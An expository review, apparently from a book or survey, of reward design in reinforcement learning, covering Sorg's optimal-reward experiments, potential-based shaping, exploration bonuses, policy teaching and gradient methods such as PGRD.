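The choice of reward made no difference at depth 0, because the bird moved at random, or at depths 8 and 9, because the objective already led to optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the best reward helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

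At these intermediate depths, when the worm is beyond the bird's planning depth, every action scores the same under the objective, so the bird moves at random until it happens to come within range. A reward for neglected actions makes it explore the grid more systematically, and once the worm is within range, the reward for eating dominates.

Sorg expects other kinds of limits to follow the same pattern, with the largest gain at some intermediate level. A nearly unbounded learner has little lost performance to recover, and a nearly helpless one cannot make use of a better reward.

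### Missing information and faulty models

The bird that could not see its worm had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It could plan any number of steps ahead, but its model left out where it had already looked. Sorg and colleagues also ran this experiment for 200,000 steps and, for comparison, added an unbounded learner that tracked which corridors could still contain the worm.

The unbounded learner ate 0.1153 worms per step, almost exactly the rate calculated for a bird that remembers where it has looked. After a meal in the middle corridor, such a bird needs 6 steps to reach and eat the next worm if its first guess is right and 12 if it is wrong, or 9 on average. After a meal in an outer corridor, it should try the middle one first, and it needs 6 steps if that guess is right and 11 if it is wrong, or 8.5 on average. Each corridor supplies a third of the meals, so the bird averages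 8⅔ steps per worm, or 0.1154 worms per step.

With the objective as its reward, the forgetful bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, fewer than two in the whole run. The best reward raised this to 0.0745 worms per step, recovering about 65% of the loss caused by the missing information, even though the bird's model predicted worms just as badly as before.

In two more environments, the bird's model was right in most places and wrong in one. In the Dark Room, the worm alternates between two corners, and a dark room covers two cells in the centre. The bird cannot tell these cells apart, and its model treats them as a single place. When the designer's objective is its reward, the bird keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model gives it some chance of coming out on the far side.

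The second environment, Windy World, has a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. In the fan's cell, 95% of moves fail and the wind pushes the bird back. The wind's direction depends on where the worm is, but in the bird's model the worm's location has no effect on the bird's movement. When its reward is the designer's objective, the bird keeps trying to push through the wind, although it would reach the worm sooner by walking around.

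Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a reward with three weighted terms for these environments. The first was for eating. The second measured how wrong the bird's model had recently been about the step it was taking. Even ordinary moves went astray 10% of the time, so the measure had to distinguish a bad model from randomness in the environment. It did this with a running average of signed errors. If the model gives a move a 0.1 probability of going astray, a move that does so counts as an error of 0.9 and a normal move as an error of −0.1. These errors average out to zero when moves really do go astray 10% of the time, but errors consistently in one direction do not cancel. The measure squares the averages so that large errors in either direction count.

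The search gave this second term a large negative weight, −0.963 in the Dark Room. This penalty causes a problem at the start of the bird's life, when the model is wrong about everything and it would be safest to avoid learning. The third term offset this with a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried, and the bonus faded as the bird gained experience.

| Environment | Random movement | Objective as reward | Best reward found | Comparison learner |
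|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy World | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

*Worms eaten per step over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.*

In the last two rows, the best reward closes almost the whole gap to a comparison learner that is weaker than the one in the first row. This comparison learner is the best of those that avoid the troublesome cells. The penalty taught the bird to take a detour, but a learner that could keep track of its position in the dark would probably walk straight through the room, so 0.0903 is only a lower bound on what an unbounded learner could achieve.

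The weights transferred well between the two environments. Those found for the Dark Room gave 0.0782 in Windy World, and those found for Windy World gave 0.0896 in the Dark Room. A rounded set (0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for rarely tried actions) did about as well as either. This supports the idea that a good reward fits the learner's weakness more than the layout of one grid. The test was mild, though, because both environments used the same learner and each was built to break one assumption of the same model.

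### Rewards for exploring

Researchers were adding rewards for exploration, called *exploration bonuses*, well before anyone posed the optimal reward problem, mostly to make programs learn faster. Sorg interprets these bonuses as a way to compensate for a shortcut in planning.

Suppose a learner does not know which of many possible environments it is in, and assigns a probability to each. A Bayes-optimal planner considers how each action might change those probabilities, because an action that earns no reward now may reveal something useful for later. This usually takes far too much computation, since the planner has to work through every set of probabilities it might come to hold. A simpler method is to average the possible environments together and plan in the average. The learner still updates its probabilities after every step, but it plans as if it will learn nothing more, so it assigns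 no value to gaining information.

Sorg restores some of that value with a bonus for uncertainty. When the learner knows the objective reward and is unsure only about where its actions lead, the bonus is

β √( Σ Var[ T(s′ | s, a) ] )

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The variance measures how unsure the learner is about that probability, the sum is over all possible next states, and β sets the size of the bonus. The learner gets no bonus for tossing a coin it knows to be fair, even though each toss is random. It does get a large bonus for flipping a switch whose effect is unknown, until it has tried the switch. Sorg proves that with a suitable β the learner will, with high probability, behave almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

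Earlier bonuses depended only on n, the number of times the learner had tried an action in a state. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng used β/(n + 1), and Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman used β/√n. If the learner's beliefs about different actions are independent, Sorg's bonus also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it behaves much like Strehl and Littman's. The two differ when evidence about one place is also informative about another.

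Sorg tested this in Hunt the Wumpus, an old computer game and a textbook exercise in reasoning under uncertainty. A learner enters a cave of 16 cells. One cell holds the wumpus, a monster that eats anyone who enters its cell, and each cell has a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The learner can smell the wumpus from a neighbouring cell and feel a breeze next to a pit, but it can't tell which direction either comes from. It has one arrow. Killing the wumpus scores 1, any other step scores −0.01, and a miss or a death ends the game. The cave is new each time, so the learner can't use what it learned by dying in an earlier one.

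Planning in the average cave, the learner scored 0.266 per game when its reward was the objective alone. It walked in a straight line until it felt a breeze, then usually fired toward the largest unexplored area. With the uncertainty bonus it scored 0.508, because it took some risks to locate the wumpus before shooting. The two count-based bonuses hardly helped, scoring 0.293 and 0.291. Larger versions of the β/√n bonus greatly hurt performance because the learner spent most of its time on safe actions, such as turning in circles, that counted as new but gave it no information.

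The theorem gives this result only limited support. Sorg found the β value of 0.24 by searching, and he notes that the best value in practice is usually much smaller than his proofs require. The learner was also not optimal, because it sometimes kept looking for pits after it had located the wumpus.

A simpler test shows how the benefit depends on what the learner already knows. In a chain of five states, one action leads slowly to a large reward and the other gives a small reward at once. A learner that started with no useful knowledge of the chain earned 3,078 in its first 1,000 steps without a bonus and 3,465 with one. A learner that knew everything except one probability earned 3,642 without the bonus and 3,645 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. This second learner had almost no room to improve, since one that knew the whole chain would earn 3,677 on average.

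### Too little time to learn

In the worms-and-fish experiment described earlier, which Sorg calls Fish-or-Bait, the learner's limit was time. It could fish after about 12,000 steps, but if its life was shorter than 26,000 steps, the best reward kept it eating worms.

The fishing learner took about 26,000 steps to catch up because it didn't begin to fish properly until step 12,000. A learner that stands in the worm corner and eats earns 0.04 per step, or about 1,040 in 26,000 steps. To match that in the remaining 14,000 steps, the fishing learner must have earned roughly 0.074 per step, which at 1 per fish means a fish every 13 or 14 steps. In a life of 20,000 steps, it would have ended with about 600, against 800 for the worm eater.

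The learner observed its position, its hunger and whether it was carrying a worm, but not how much time it had left, so it could not take the deadline into account. The designer knew the deadline and, with the learner's other settings fixed, could use that knowledge only through the choice of reward. As a result, the best reward for lifetimes of middling length penalized fishing, even though the designer valued one fish as much as 25 worms.

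An optimal reward can thus rank outcomes in the reverse of the designer's order, so inferring the designer's preferences from it would give the wrong order.

The bait helps explain why the objective still did worse in longer lives. Whatever constant Sorg added to the objective, eating a worm gave 0.04 more reward than an ordinary step, so the learner always had some incentive to eat its bait. The best reward could remove that incentive. Once both versions of the learner were fishing, the one with the best reward finished about 450 ahead, equivalent to 450 fish.

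### Could better tuning do as well?

Most of these experiments changed the reward and left the learner's other settings alone. They therefore compare A with C under only one choice of settings, which might have been a poor one. Perhaps a designer who tuned those settings with the same care could have kept the objective as the reward and done just as well.

Deeper planning sometimes removes the need for a special reward, as the planning-depth results show for a bird that looks eight steps ahead. But deeper planning takes more computing time, and a designer who doesn't have that time may still be able to change the reward. Bratman and colleagues later compared the two options using equal computing time, including the time spent finding the reward.

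In earlier work, Singh and colleagues had partly answered the objection. They chose the best learning rate and exploration rate separately for each reward in Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, and the best-performing rewards still differed from fitness.

Sorg and colleagues addressed the objection with Acrobot, a standard problem they had not designed. Two rods, joined end to end, hang from a fixed pivot, and the learner can apply force only at the joint between them. It has to swing the free end up to one rod's length above the pivot. The objective is to complete 50 attempts in as few total steps as possible.

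The learner used Q-learning, but it could not keep a table with an entry for every state because the angles and speeds of the rods vary continuously. Instead, it divided each angle and speed into k bins and shared its estimates among similar states. No k is obviously right. Using fewer bins lets the learner generalise quickly from each experience but makes it confuse situations that call for different actions, while using more lets it make finer distinctions but gives it more to learn.

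Sorg and colleagues repeated the experiment for a range of values of k, each time comparing the usual penalty of 1 per step with the best reward made up of a constant plus a multiple of the tip's height. The height ran from −1 (hanging straight down) to 1, with the goal at 0.5. The best reward was roughly the height minus 0.1 at every resolution, and it worked better than the penalty at all of them except k = 2, where the bins were too coarse for the learner to use information about height. For many starting values of k, changing the reward helped more than any change to k would have.

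This is evidence against the tuning objection, but it covers only one setting. The learning rate, initial estimates and discount factor stayed fixed, and a designer could have tuned those too. Sorg lists a joint search over the reward and the other settings as future work.

The winning reward is positive whenever the tip is higher than 0.1, and the attempt ends when the tip reaches 0.5. A learner skilled enough to hold the tip between those heights could therefore collect reward forever by never finishing. The Acrobot learner evidently lacked that skill, so the reward suited it, just as the cell-number reward suited a short-sighted planner in the corridor. A designer who later upgraded the learner would have to check the reward again.

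### Where the work gets done

For the bird with the hidden worm, it is unclear whether the memory needed to compute the reward counts as part of the learner. The bird's model had no memory of where it had been, but its new reward depended on how long ago it had taken each action in each cell, so those times had to be stored somewhere. Part of the improvement may have come from this extra memory, which the bird with the objective as its reward did not have. Sorg acknowledges that he ignored the resources needed to compute the reward and that they could be large.

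He also describes the extreme case, in which the reward is 0 for the action prescribed by whatever policy the designer chooses and −1 for every other action. A planner that looks one step ahead will then follow that policy exactly. If the policy is optimal, this reward closes the gap between A and B, but the designer has to solve the problem before writing it.

A designer could also skip rewards and search directly for the best program the machine can run, an approach Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian formalised in 1995. The best such program can't be worse than the best reward-driven learner, since reward-driven learners are programs too. Sorg argues for working through the reward on practical grounds. A learner combines its reward with what it has learned about its surroundings, so the same reward can produce different behaviour in different places. With the penalty for model error,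 the bird went around a dark room in one grid and around a fan in another. A fixed list of moves would have worked in only one of the grids.

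## Can extra reward speed up learning without changing the best behaviour?

Designers often keep the objective as the learner's reward and add a small reward for progress, so that the learner gets feedback before it first succeeds. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) did this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, with a program that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

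Researchers call extra reward of this kind *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that cannot make circling worthwhile. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), known as its *potential*. For a step from s to s′, the learner then receives the objective reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potentials the designer picks, the policies that are optimal with this extra reward are exactly the ones that were optimal without it.

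### Why a loop earns nothing

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on this theorem, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle example to a row of places leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so a rider who goes forward and back gains 1. By repeating this often enough, the rider can collect more than 100 without reaching the goal.

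If the places instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back subtracts 3. Going forward and back then earns a total of (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no extra reward.

The general proof adds up the extra reward over a run. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

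This is a telescoping sum, so the potentials of the states in the middle cancel. As the run gets longer, discounting shrinks the last state's term towards 0. If the run can end, the designer removes that term by setting the final state's potential to 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the learner started. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

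Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary if the designer assumes nothing further about the environment. Any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can lead to a worse policy in some environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, in which the extra reward around every closed loop must add up to 0. If the total for some loop were positive, there could be an environment where each trip round it reduced the designer's reward by slightly less than that total, and the learner would keep going round. If the total were negative, the learner could avoid a loop that would benefit the designer.

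A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. In the corridor, a penalty of 5 for moving left from cell 2 cannot change the best policy, which never moves left, but no choice of potentials produces this penalty. Staying in cell 0 earns no extra reward, so Φ(0) must be 0. Moving right earns no extra reward either, so the other potentials must also be 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by working out all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

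### Choosing the potentials

A potential that leaves the best behaviour unchanged may not speed up learning. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which in the corridor is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0, 1 and 2. Moving right then earns 0 in every cell, while moving left earns −0.081, −0.171 and −0.19 respectively, so the learner can find the best action from the next reward alone.

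A designer who knew these values would have little need for a learner, so in practice potentials are estimates. Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates in a grid where every step gave a reward of −1. An attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, so trying to move towards the goal made about 0.8 of a step's progress on average. They therefore set each cell's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −10 for a cell eight moves away.

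In a harder version, the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the estimated number of steps to the goal and n is the number of subgoals reached so far. The 0.5 is presumably there because the learner is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. A designer can write either formula without first solving the task.

The learner can also estimate the potentials itself. Sorg describes systems that learn a model of the environment, compute values from it and use those values as potentials for shaping. The potentials then change as the model improves. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and Kudenko with extending the theorem to potentials that change over time.

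### The same effect without extra reward

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner can get the benefit of shaping without receiving a shaping reward. The paper compares a Q-learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives only the objective reward but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. If both go through the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step.

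Suppose both are in cell 2 of the corridor and move left, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the ideal potentials. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0. It receives a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 and lowers its estimate by a tenth of 0.19, to −0.019. The other learner starts with an estimate of 1 and receives no reward. Its best estimate in cell 1 is 0.9, discounted to 0.81, which is 0.19 below its current estimate. It therefore also lowers its estimate by 0.019, to 0.981.

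The two tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), and Wiewiora proves by induction that they always will. The difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best. A learner that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes explores at random therefore behaves the same either way.

This makes precise the earlier point that a small penalty for ordinary steps encouraged exploration in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment. If every state has a potential of 1 and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 on every step. For a Q-learner in a world without an end state, subtracting 0.01 from every reward has the same effect as raising all the initial estimates by 1.

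Wiewiora concludes that a designer whose learner keeps a table should set the initial values and leave the reward alone. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous and the learner cannot store a separate estimate for each one. He also warns that poor potentials can slow learning severely, even though they don't change the best policy. When a learner has to find a goal and its initial estimates are too low, the time it takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

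### When the learner cannot reach the best policy

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it doesn't determine which one a limited learner will follow. In the corridor, suppose the designer uses the cell numbers as potentials, with 0 for cell 3 because the run ends there. A planner that looks two steps ahead gets stuck, even though the potentials rise towards the goal. In cell 2, finishing gives 1 from the objective and −2 from shaping, a total of −1. Stepping back gives −1.1 and returning gives 0.8, for a discounted total of −1.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.38. Since this is higher than −1, the planner steps back, and it does so again each time it returns to cell 2.

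| Steps the learner looks ahead | Objective alone | Shaping with cell numbers | Shaping with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | never arrives | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | never arrives | 3 |

*Average number of steps from cell 0 to cell 3. Both shaping rewards are added to the objective.*

The proof relied on the last term of the sum shrinking to 0. For a planner that stops after two steps, that term is still nearly full size, and the planner overrates cell 2, whose potential of 2 is twice its true value. Discounting shrinks the term as the planner looks further ahead, and with at least nine steps the planner goes straight to cell 3 again. But for the planners in between, a reward that provably preserves the best policy can work worse than the objective alone.

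Preserving the best policy can also be the wrong aim. The best rewards for the short-lived worm eater and the bird in the Dark Room led them to act differently from a learner without their limits. A designer who insisted on preserving the optimal policies would have had to reject both.

Most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler extra rewards that can change the best policy, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot. This is evidence of what engineers tend to use more than of which method works better.

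### Scores at the edge of the planner's view

Programmers of game-playing machines have long had their own remedy for short planning depth. The possible futures from the current state form a tree, and the planner stops at the tree's *leaves*. A *leaf-evaluation score* L estimates how much a leaf is worth, so that the planner does not treat everything beyond it as worthless. If the planner looks H steps ahead, it values a path through the tree at

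(discounted objective reward along the path) + γᴴL(leaf)

Sorg proved that this amounts to potential-based shaping. With L as the potential, the shaping reward along a path adds up to γᴴL(leaf) − L(root), where the root is the current state. Every path starts at the same root, so subtracting L(root) doesn't change which path scores best. The corridor planner turned back because a leaf in cell 2 scored 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, while finishing scored only 1.

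Neither shaping nor a leaf score can make the planner prefer one of two paths that have the same start, end and objective return. A general reward function can, because it can reward or penalise what happens along the way. General rewards can therefore produce every ranking of policies that leaf scores can, and some others.

Whether this extra freedom helps depends on the planner's errors. If its only fault is that it stops too early, using the true value of each leaf corrects this completely, and no reward can do better. But planners for large problems also take shortcuts inside the tree. *Sparse Sampling* draws only a few random outcomes for each action, so its estimates are noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. *UCT*, a planner used in many game-playing programs, simulates many sequences and averages their returns. The early sequences contain many bad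 moves, which distort the estimates for the actions that led to them. These errors occur throughout the tree, and a score at the leaves can do little to correct them.

### Marble Maze and Othello

Sorg tested the idea in Marble Maze, a 5-by-5 grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. A learner that falls into a pit goes back to the start, and 20% of moves slip sideways. A gradient method tuned two kinds of reward. The shaping reward had one adjustable number for each cell, and the general reward had one for each combination of cell, action and next cell.

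With Sparse Sampling, the general reward led to better performance than leaf scores at every planning depth, and the learner came close to optimal. Leaf scores helped less as the planner looked further ahead. Even with the true values at the leaves, looking one step ahead worked better than looking three, because more sampling errors can accumulate in a deeper tree. Sorg then removed the slipping to isolate the errors that UCT makes by averaging in bad moves, and the general reward again led to better performance than leaf scores. At a depth of 5, leaf scores tuned for the planner also did better than the true values, so the best leaf scores, like the best rewards, depend on the planner.

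The general reward had many more numbers to adjust, which makes the comparison less fair. In such a small maze, it could simply mark the right moves. The Othello experiment avoided this problem by scoring positions with the same 64 weights, one for each square, in both kinds of reward. The shaping reward was the change in score after each move, so only the last position in a simulated sequence counted. The general reward was the score itself, added after each move. Holding a valuable square for ten moves therefore earned more than taking it at the end.

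Sorg's learner played black with UCT and 100 simulated sequences per move. Its opponent used the same planner with the objective reward, which gave 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The results depended on how far ahead the two players looked:

- At 2 moves, the general reward did no better than leaf scores. The sequences were too short for the route to matter much.
- At 16 moves, the general reward beat all the leaf scores Sorg tried.
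- At 32 moves, about half a game, the best general reward and the best leaf score were statistically indistinguishable.

Sorg suspects that 100 simulations were too few for sequences of 32 moves and that the resulting errors overwhelmed both methods, but he did not test this with more simulations. One clear win at three depths is modest support for general rewards in a large game, especially against a single fixed type of opponent. The proof did not guarantee a stronger result, because neither family of Othello rewards contained the other.

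The experiment better supports fitting the reward to the planner. Some of the leaf scores came from SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimated the values of positions without regard to how UCT would use them. At 16 and 32 moves, the learner with these scores improved at first and then got worse with more training. It improved steadily with the scores and rewards that the gradient method tuned for UCT.

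### When the designer already knows the right behaviour

Sometimes the designer already knows a good policy and wants another learner to acquire it quickly. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studies a teacher who knows the optimal policy and its values. The teacher could use these values as potentials, but the resulting reward would be hard for people to check because it assigns numbers to moves throughout the environment.

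Devidze therefore looks for rewards that are also *interpretable*, for example because few situations earn a reward or because a small decision tree describes them. The rewards should still be *informative*, meaning that they speed up learning, and the policy they teach should remain optimal under the original reward. These aims can conflict. In a long corridor, a single reward at the end is easy to interpret but gives a beginner almost no guidance. A beginner would learn much more from a reward value for each move.

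One method in the dissertation sets the reward once, before learning begins. Another keeps redesigning it as the learner's policy changes, so learners that start with different policies receive different rewards. In a third, the learner builds its own reward without a teacher, using exploration bonuses and other intrinsic rewards. Devidze tested these methods in small environments, such as a grid of rooms and a line on which the learner must pick up a key before going to the goal.

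In *policy teaching*, the designer wants to change the learner's best behaviour, so potential-based shaping cannot help. The learner already has a reward and pursues it almost optimally, and the designer has reason to keep any change to that reward small. A principal has to pay for incentives, and an attacker who tampers with a reward wants to avoid notice.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, consider a designer who changes the reward to rule out certain actions. The designer minimises the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the reward, minus λ times the learner's performance under the original reward, where λ sets how much performance matters. Because the learner might choose any policy that is nearly optimal under the new reward, all such policies must avoid the forbidden actions.

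The solution is simple when actions do not affect which state comes next. Suppose a forbidden action earns 10, the only permitted action earns 4, and the permitted action must earn at least 1 more than the forbidden one. The designer could raise the 4 to 11, a change of 7. Raising the 4 to 7.5 and lowering the 10 to 6.5 is a smaller change overall, about 4.9 in Euclidean distance, because this distance is smaller when a change is split across several rewards.

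In general the problem is much harder. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to get within a large factor of the lowest cost, so almost certainly no efficient method can always do this. They found this surprising because making a learner follow one specified policy is comparatively easy. The difficulty lies in choosing among the permitted policies, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

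Their own method starts from the permitted policy that performs best and looks for nearby policies that can be taught with smaller changes to the reward. In one of three small test grids, the original reward favours walking on grass, which the designer wants to protect. The best permitted policy goes around the grass to the same goal. The method instead chose a policy that leads to a different goal, where the learner collects less of the original reward but the reward needs less changing. On a score that combines the size of the reward change with performance, where lower is better, this policy scored 7.92 and the best permitted policy scored 9.46.

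Changing the reward helps the designer here because the original reward leaves out the designer's wish that the learner keep off the grass, not because these learners are limited in the way the bird or the short-sighted planner was.

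## How can a good reward be found, and is the search worth its cost?

Finding a good reward takes two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, the learner looks for good behaviour under the reward it has. In the outer search, the designer compares rewards by the behaviour they lead to. Each reward the designer tries needs new runs of the inner search, so the total computation is the number of rewards tried multiplied by the computation needed to test each one.

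Suppose a designer tests the three corridor rewards on the planner that looks one step ahead, with 100 runs each, and stops any run after 50 steps. The planner takes about 700 steps in total with the objective as its reward and 300 with the cell-number reward. The worst candidate, the objective plus 2 for cell 1, takes the most steps to test, 5,000, because the planner never arrives. The best candidate saves 4 steps a run compared with the objective, so the designer makes up the roughly 6,000 steps of testing after about 1,500 further runs. The search isn't worthwhile for a designer who needs only a few hundred runs.

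### Lists and evolved programs

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested every candidate reward on a list. In Hungry-Thirsty, running each of the 3,240 candidates for one lifetime of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps, and they needed several lifetimes per candidate to average out luck. Such lists grow exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters. With five possible values for each parameter, three parameters give 125 candidates and ten give almost ten million.

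With a longer list of rewards, luck is also likely to inflate the best score more. If all 3,240 rewards were equally good, and the errors in their averages were independent and normally distributed, the best-looking reward would score about 3.6 standard errors above its true value. The designer can correct for this by testing the leading candidates again on new lifetimes, which takes more steps.

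Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with *genetic programming*, a search over small computer programs. Each program computes a reward from the learner's situation. The search scores each program by the fitness of learners that use it, then varies the better programs to produce the next generation.

The evolved rewards did better in Hungry-Thirsty than the best reward on the list, even when they depended only on hunger and thirst. Niekum attributes this to evolution not being confined to a coarse set of values. When the programs could also use the learner's position, the search lagged until about the tenth generation and then found slightly better rewards. Adding two or four meaningless random variables slowed it only a little. They would have hampered a search over a list much more, because one extra variable with five values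 turns the four combinations of hunger and thirst into twenty, each needing its own number. However, Niekum does not say how many lifetimes the evolutionary search used, so the experiment does not show that it finds rewards with less computation.

In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say that a reward search should be especially useful when a learner faces a range of environments, a changing environment or a short life. W. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, observes that the gain looks slight when the environment stays the same and larger when it changes or the learner's life is short. This fits the idea that a better reward compensates for a lack of learning time. Researchers have also kept using evolution for larger problems. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) cites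 2019 work by Jaderberg and colleagues that evolved the internal rewards a learner received for events that earned game points.

### Differentiating through the plan

Searching a list and evolutionary search both ignore how the learner works and use only the score it gets with each reward. Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), uses the way a planner turns rewards into actions to improve its reward during a single lifetime. PGRD calculates a *gradient*, which gives the effect on the objective return of a small change in each of the reward's adjustable numbers. It then changes all the numbers at once in the direction that raises the return.

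The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the learner has just eaten or how long ago it visited a place:

R(o, a) = θ₁φ₁(o, a) + θ₂φ₂(o, a) + …

Here o is an observation, a is an action, each φ is a feature, and the method learns the weights θ. The learner plans d steps ahead with the same recursion as the earlier limited-depth planners, except that depth 0 already includes the next reward (Q₀ = R). Depth d here therefore corresponds to depth d + 1 in earlier sections.

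A planner that always took the best-scoring action would be hard to improve gradually, because most small changes in the weights would leave its behaviour exactly as it was. PGRD's planner instead chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its score:

μ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b))

The sum is over all available actions b, and a high τ makes the best action nearly certain. The gradient of the scores follows a recursion of its own:

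∇Q_d(o, a) = φ(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*), with ∇Q₀ = φ

Here T(o′ | o, a) is the probability that the learner's model gives to observing o′ after action a, the sum is over all possible o′, and b* is the action that the planner would take after o′. In effect, the recursion adds up how much of each feature the planner expects to collect along its plan, with later amounts discounted. The planner can do this calculation while it plans. Changing a weight then changes the probability of action a in proportion to

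∇μ(a) / μ(a) = τ [ ∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b) ]

This is positive for a feature if action a leads to more of it than the planner's average choice does. After each step, the method updates a running record z of such terms, and then the weights:

z ← βz + ∇μ(a) / μ(a)

θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ)

The r in the last line is the *objective* reward. When it arrives, the weights move in the direction that makes the recent choices more likely. β sets how long the record lasts, α sets the size of the change, and λ pulls the weights towards 0 to keep them bounded.

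A depth-0 planner in a corridor, with τ = 1, has a reward equal to the objective plus w times the number of the cell it enters, where w starts at 0. In cell 1 both moves score 0, so it goes right with probability 0.5. The moves lead to cells 2 and 0, which average 1, so moving right adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the record. In cell 2 the planner goes right with probability 0.73, which makes the average cell number 2.46, so moving right adds 3 − 2.46 = 0.54. With β = 0.9, the record is 0.9 × 1 + 0.54 = 1.44 when the planner enters cell 3 and receives 1 from the objective. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0, w rises to 0.144, and the planner goes right with probability 0.57 on its next visit to cell 1. One success has increased the weight on cell number without the designer having to test any alternative rewards.

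Sorg and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the weights converge to stable points where the estimated gradient balances the pull towards 0. The theorem requires λ above 0 and shrinking step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. It also assumes a fixed model, finitely many states, and a long-run average that does not depend on where the learner starts. The weights must never land exactly where two plans tie, because the gradient does not exist there. Under these conditions the method typically ends near a *local optimum*, a reward that no small change improves, though a very different reward may be better.

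### What PGRD gained at each depth

Sorg and colleagues first tested PGRD on the foraging bird that can see its worm. One bird started with the objective as its reward and adapted it with PGRD, while another kept the objective throughout. At every planning depth below 6, the bird that adapted its reward ate significantly more over 5,000 steps. At depth 6, where the bird can always plan its next meal, adapting the reward made no difference. Deeper planners also did better than shallow ones.

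When the reward had a separate weight for every combination of observation and action, birds at all planning depths approached the best possible rate. With a smaller set of features, based mostly on how recently the bird had visited a place or taken an action there, birds at depths 0 to 2 fell short of that rate, but birds at depths 3 to 5 reached it sooner than with the separate weights.

Another test gave the bird a wrong model in which no walls separated the corridors. The full table of weights can overcome any model. To make the planner arrive at a chosen set of scores C, the designer sets

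R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, b)

where the maximum is over the next action b. The planning calculation then returns exactly C. Birds at all depths did eventually reach the best rate, but the bad model slowed them by a factor of more than ten. The depth-0 bird, which ignored the model, learned fastest. A reward table this large amounts to a stored policy, and a planner with a bad model only makes it harder to fill in.

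These experiments went beyond what the theorem covers. They used a constant step size and set λ to 0, and in two of the four experiments the learner's model was still changing. For the foraging tests, Sorg and colleagues also chose the best α and β separately for each depth. This tuning is a third search, outside the other two, and the learning curves do not include the extra runs it required.

### Differentiating through a lifetime of learning

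PGRD's planner has to learn only its reward and, in some tests, its model. A learner such as Q-learning is harder to differentiate because its behaviour depends on all the rewards it has received. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) calculated the gradient for SARSA by working backwards from the last step of a lifetime. At each step they worked out how a change in the reward would have changed the learner's estimates, how the new estimates would have changed its choices, and how those choices would have affected fitness.

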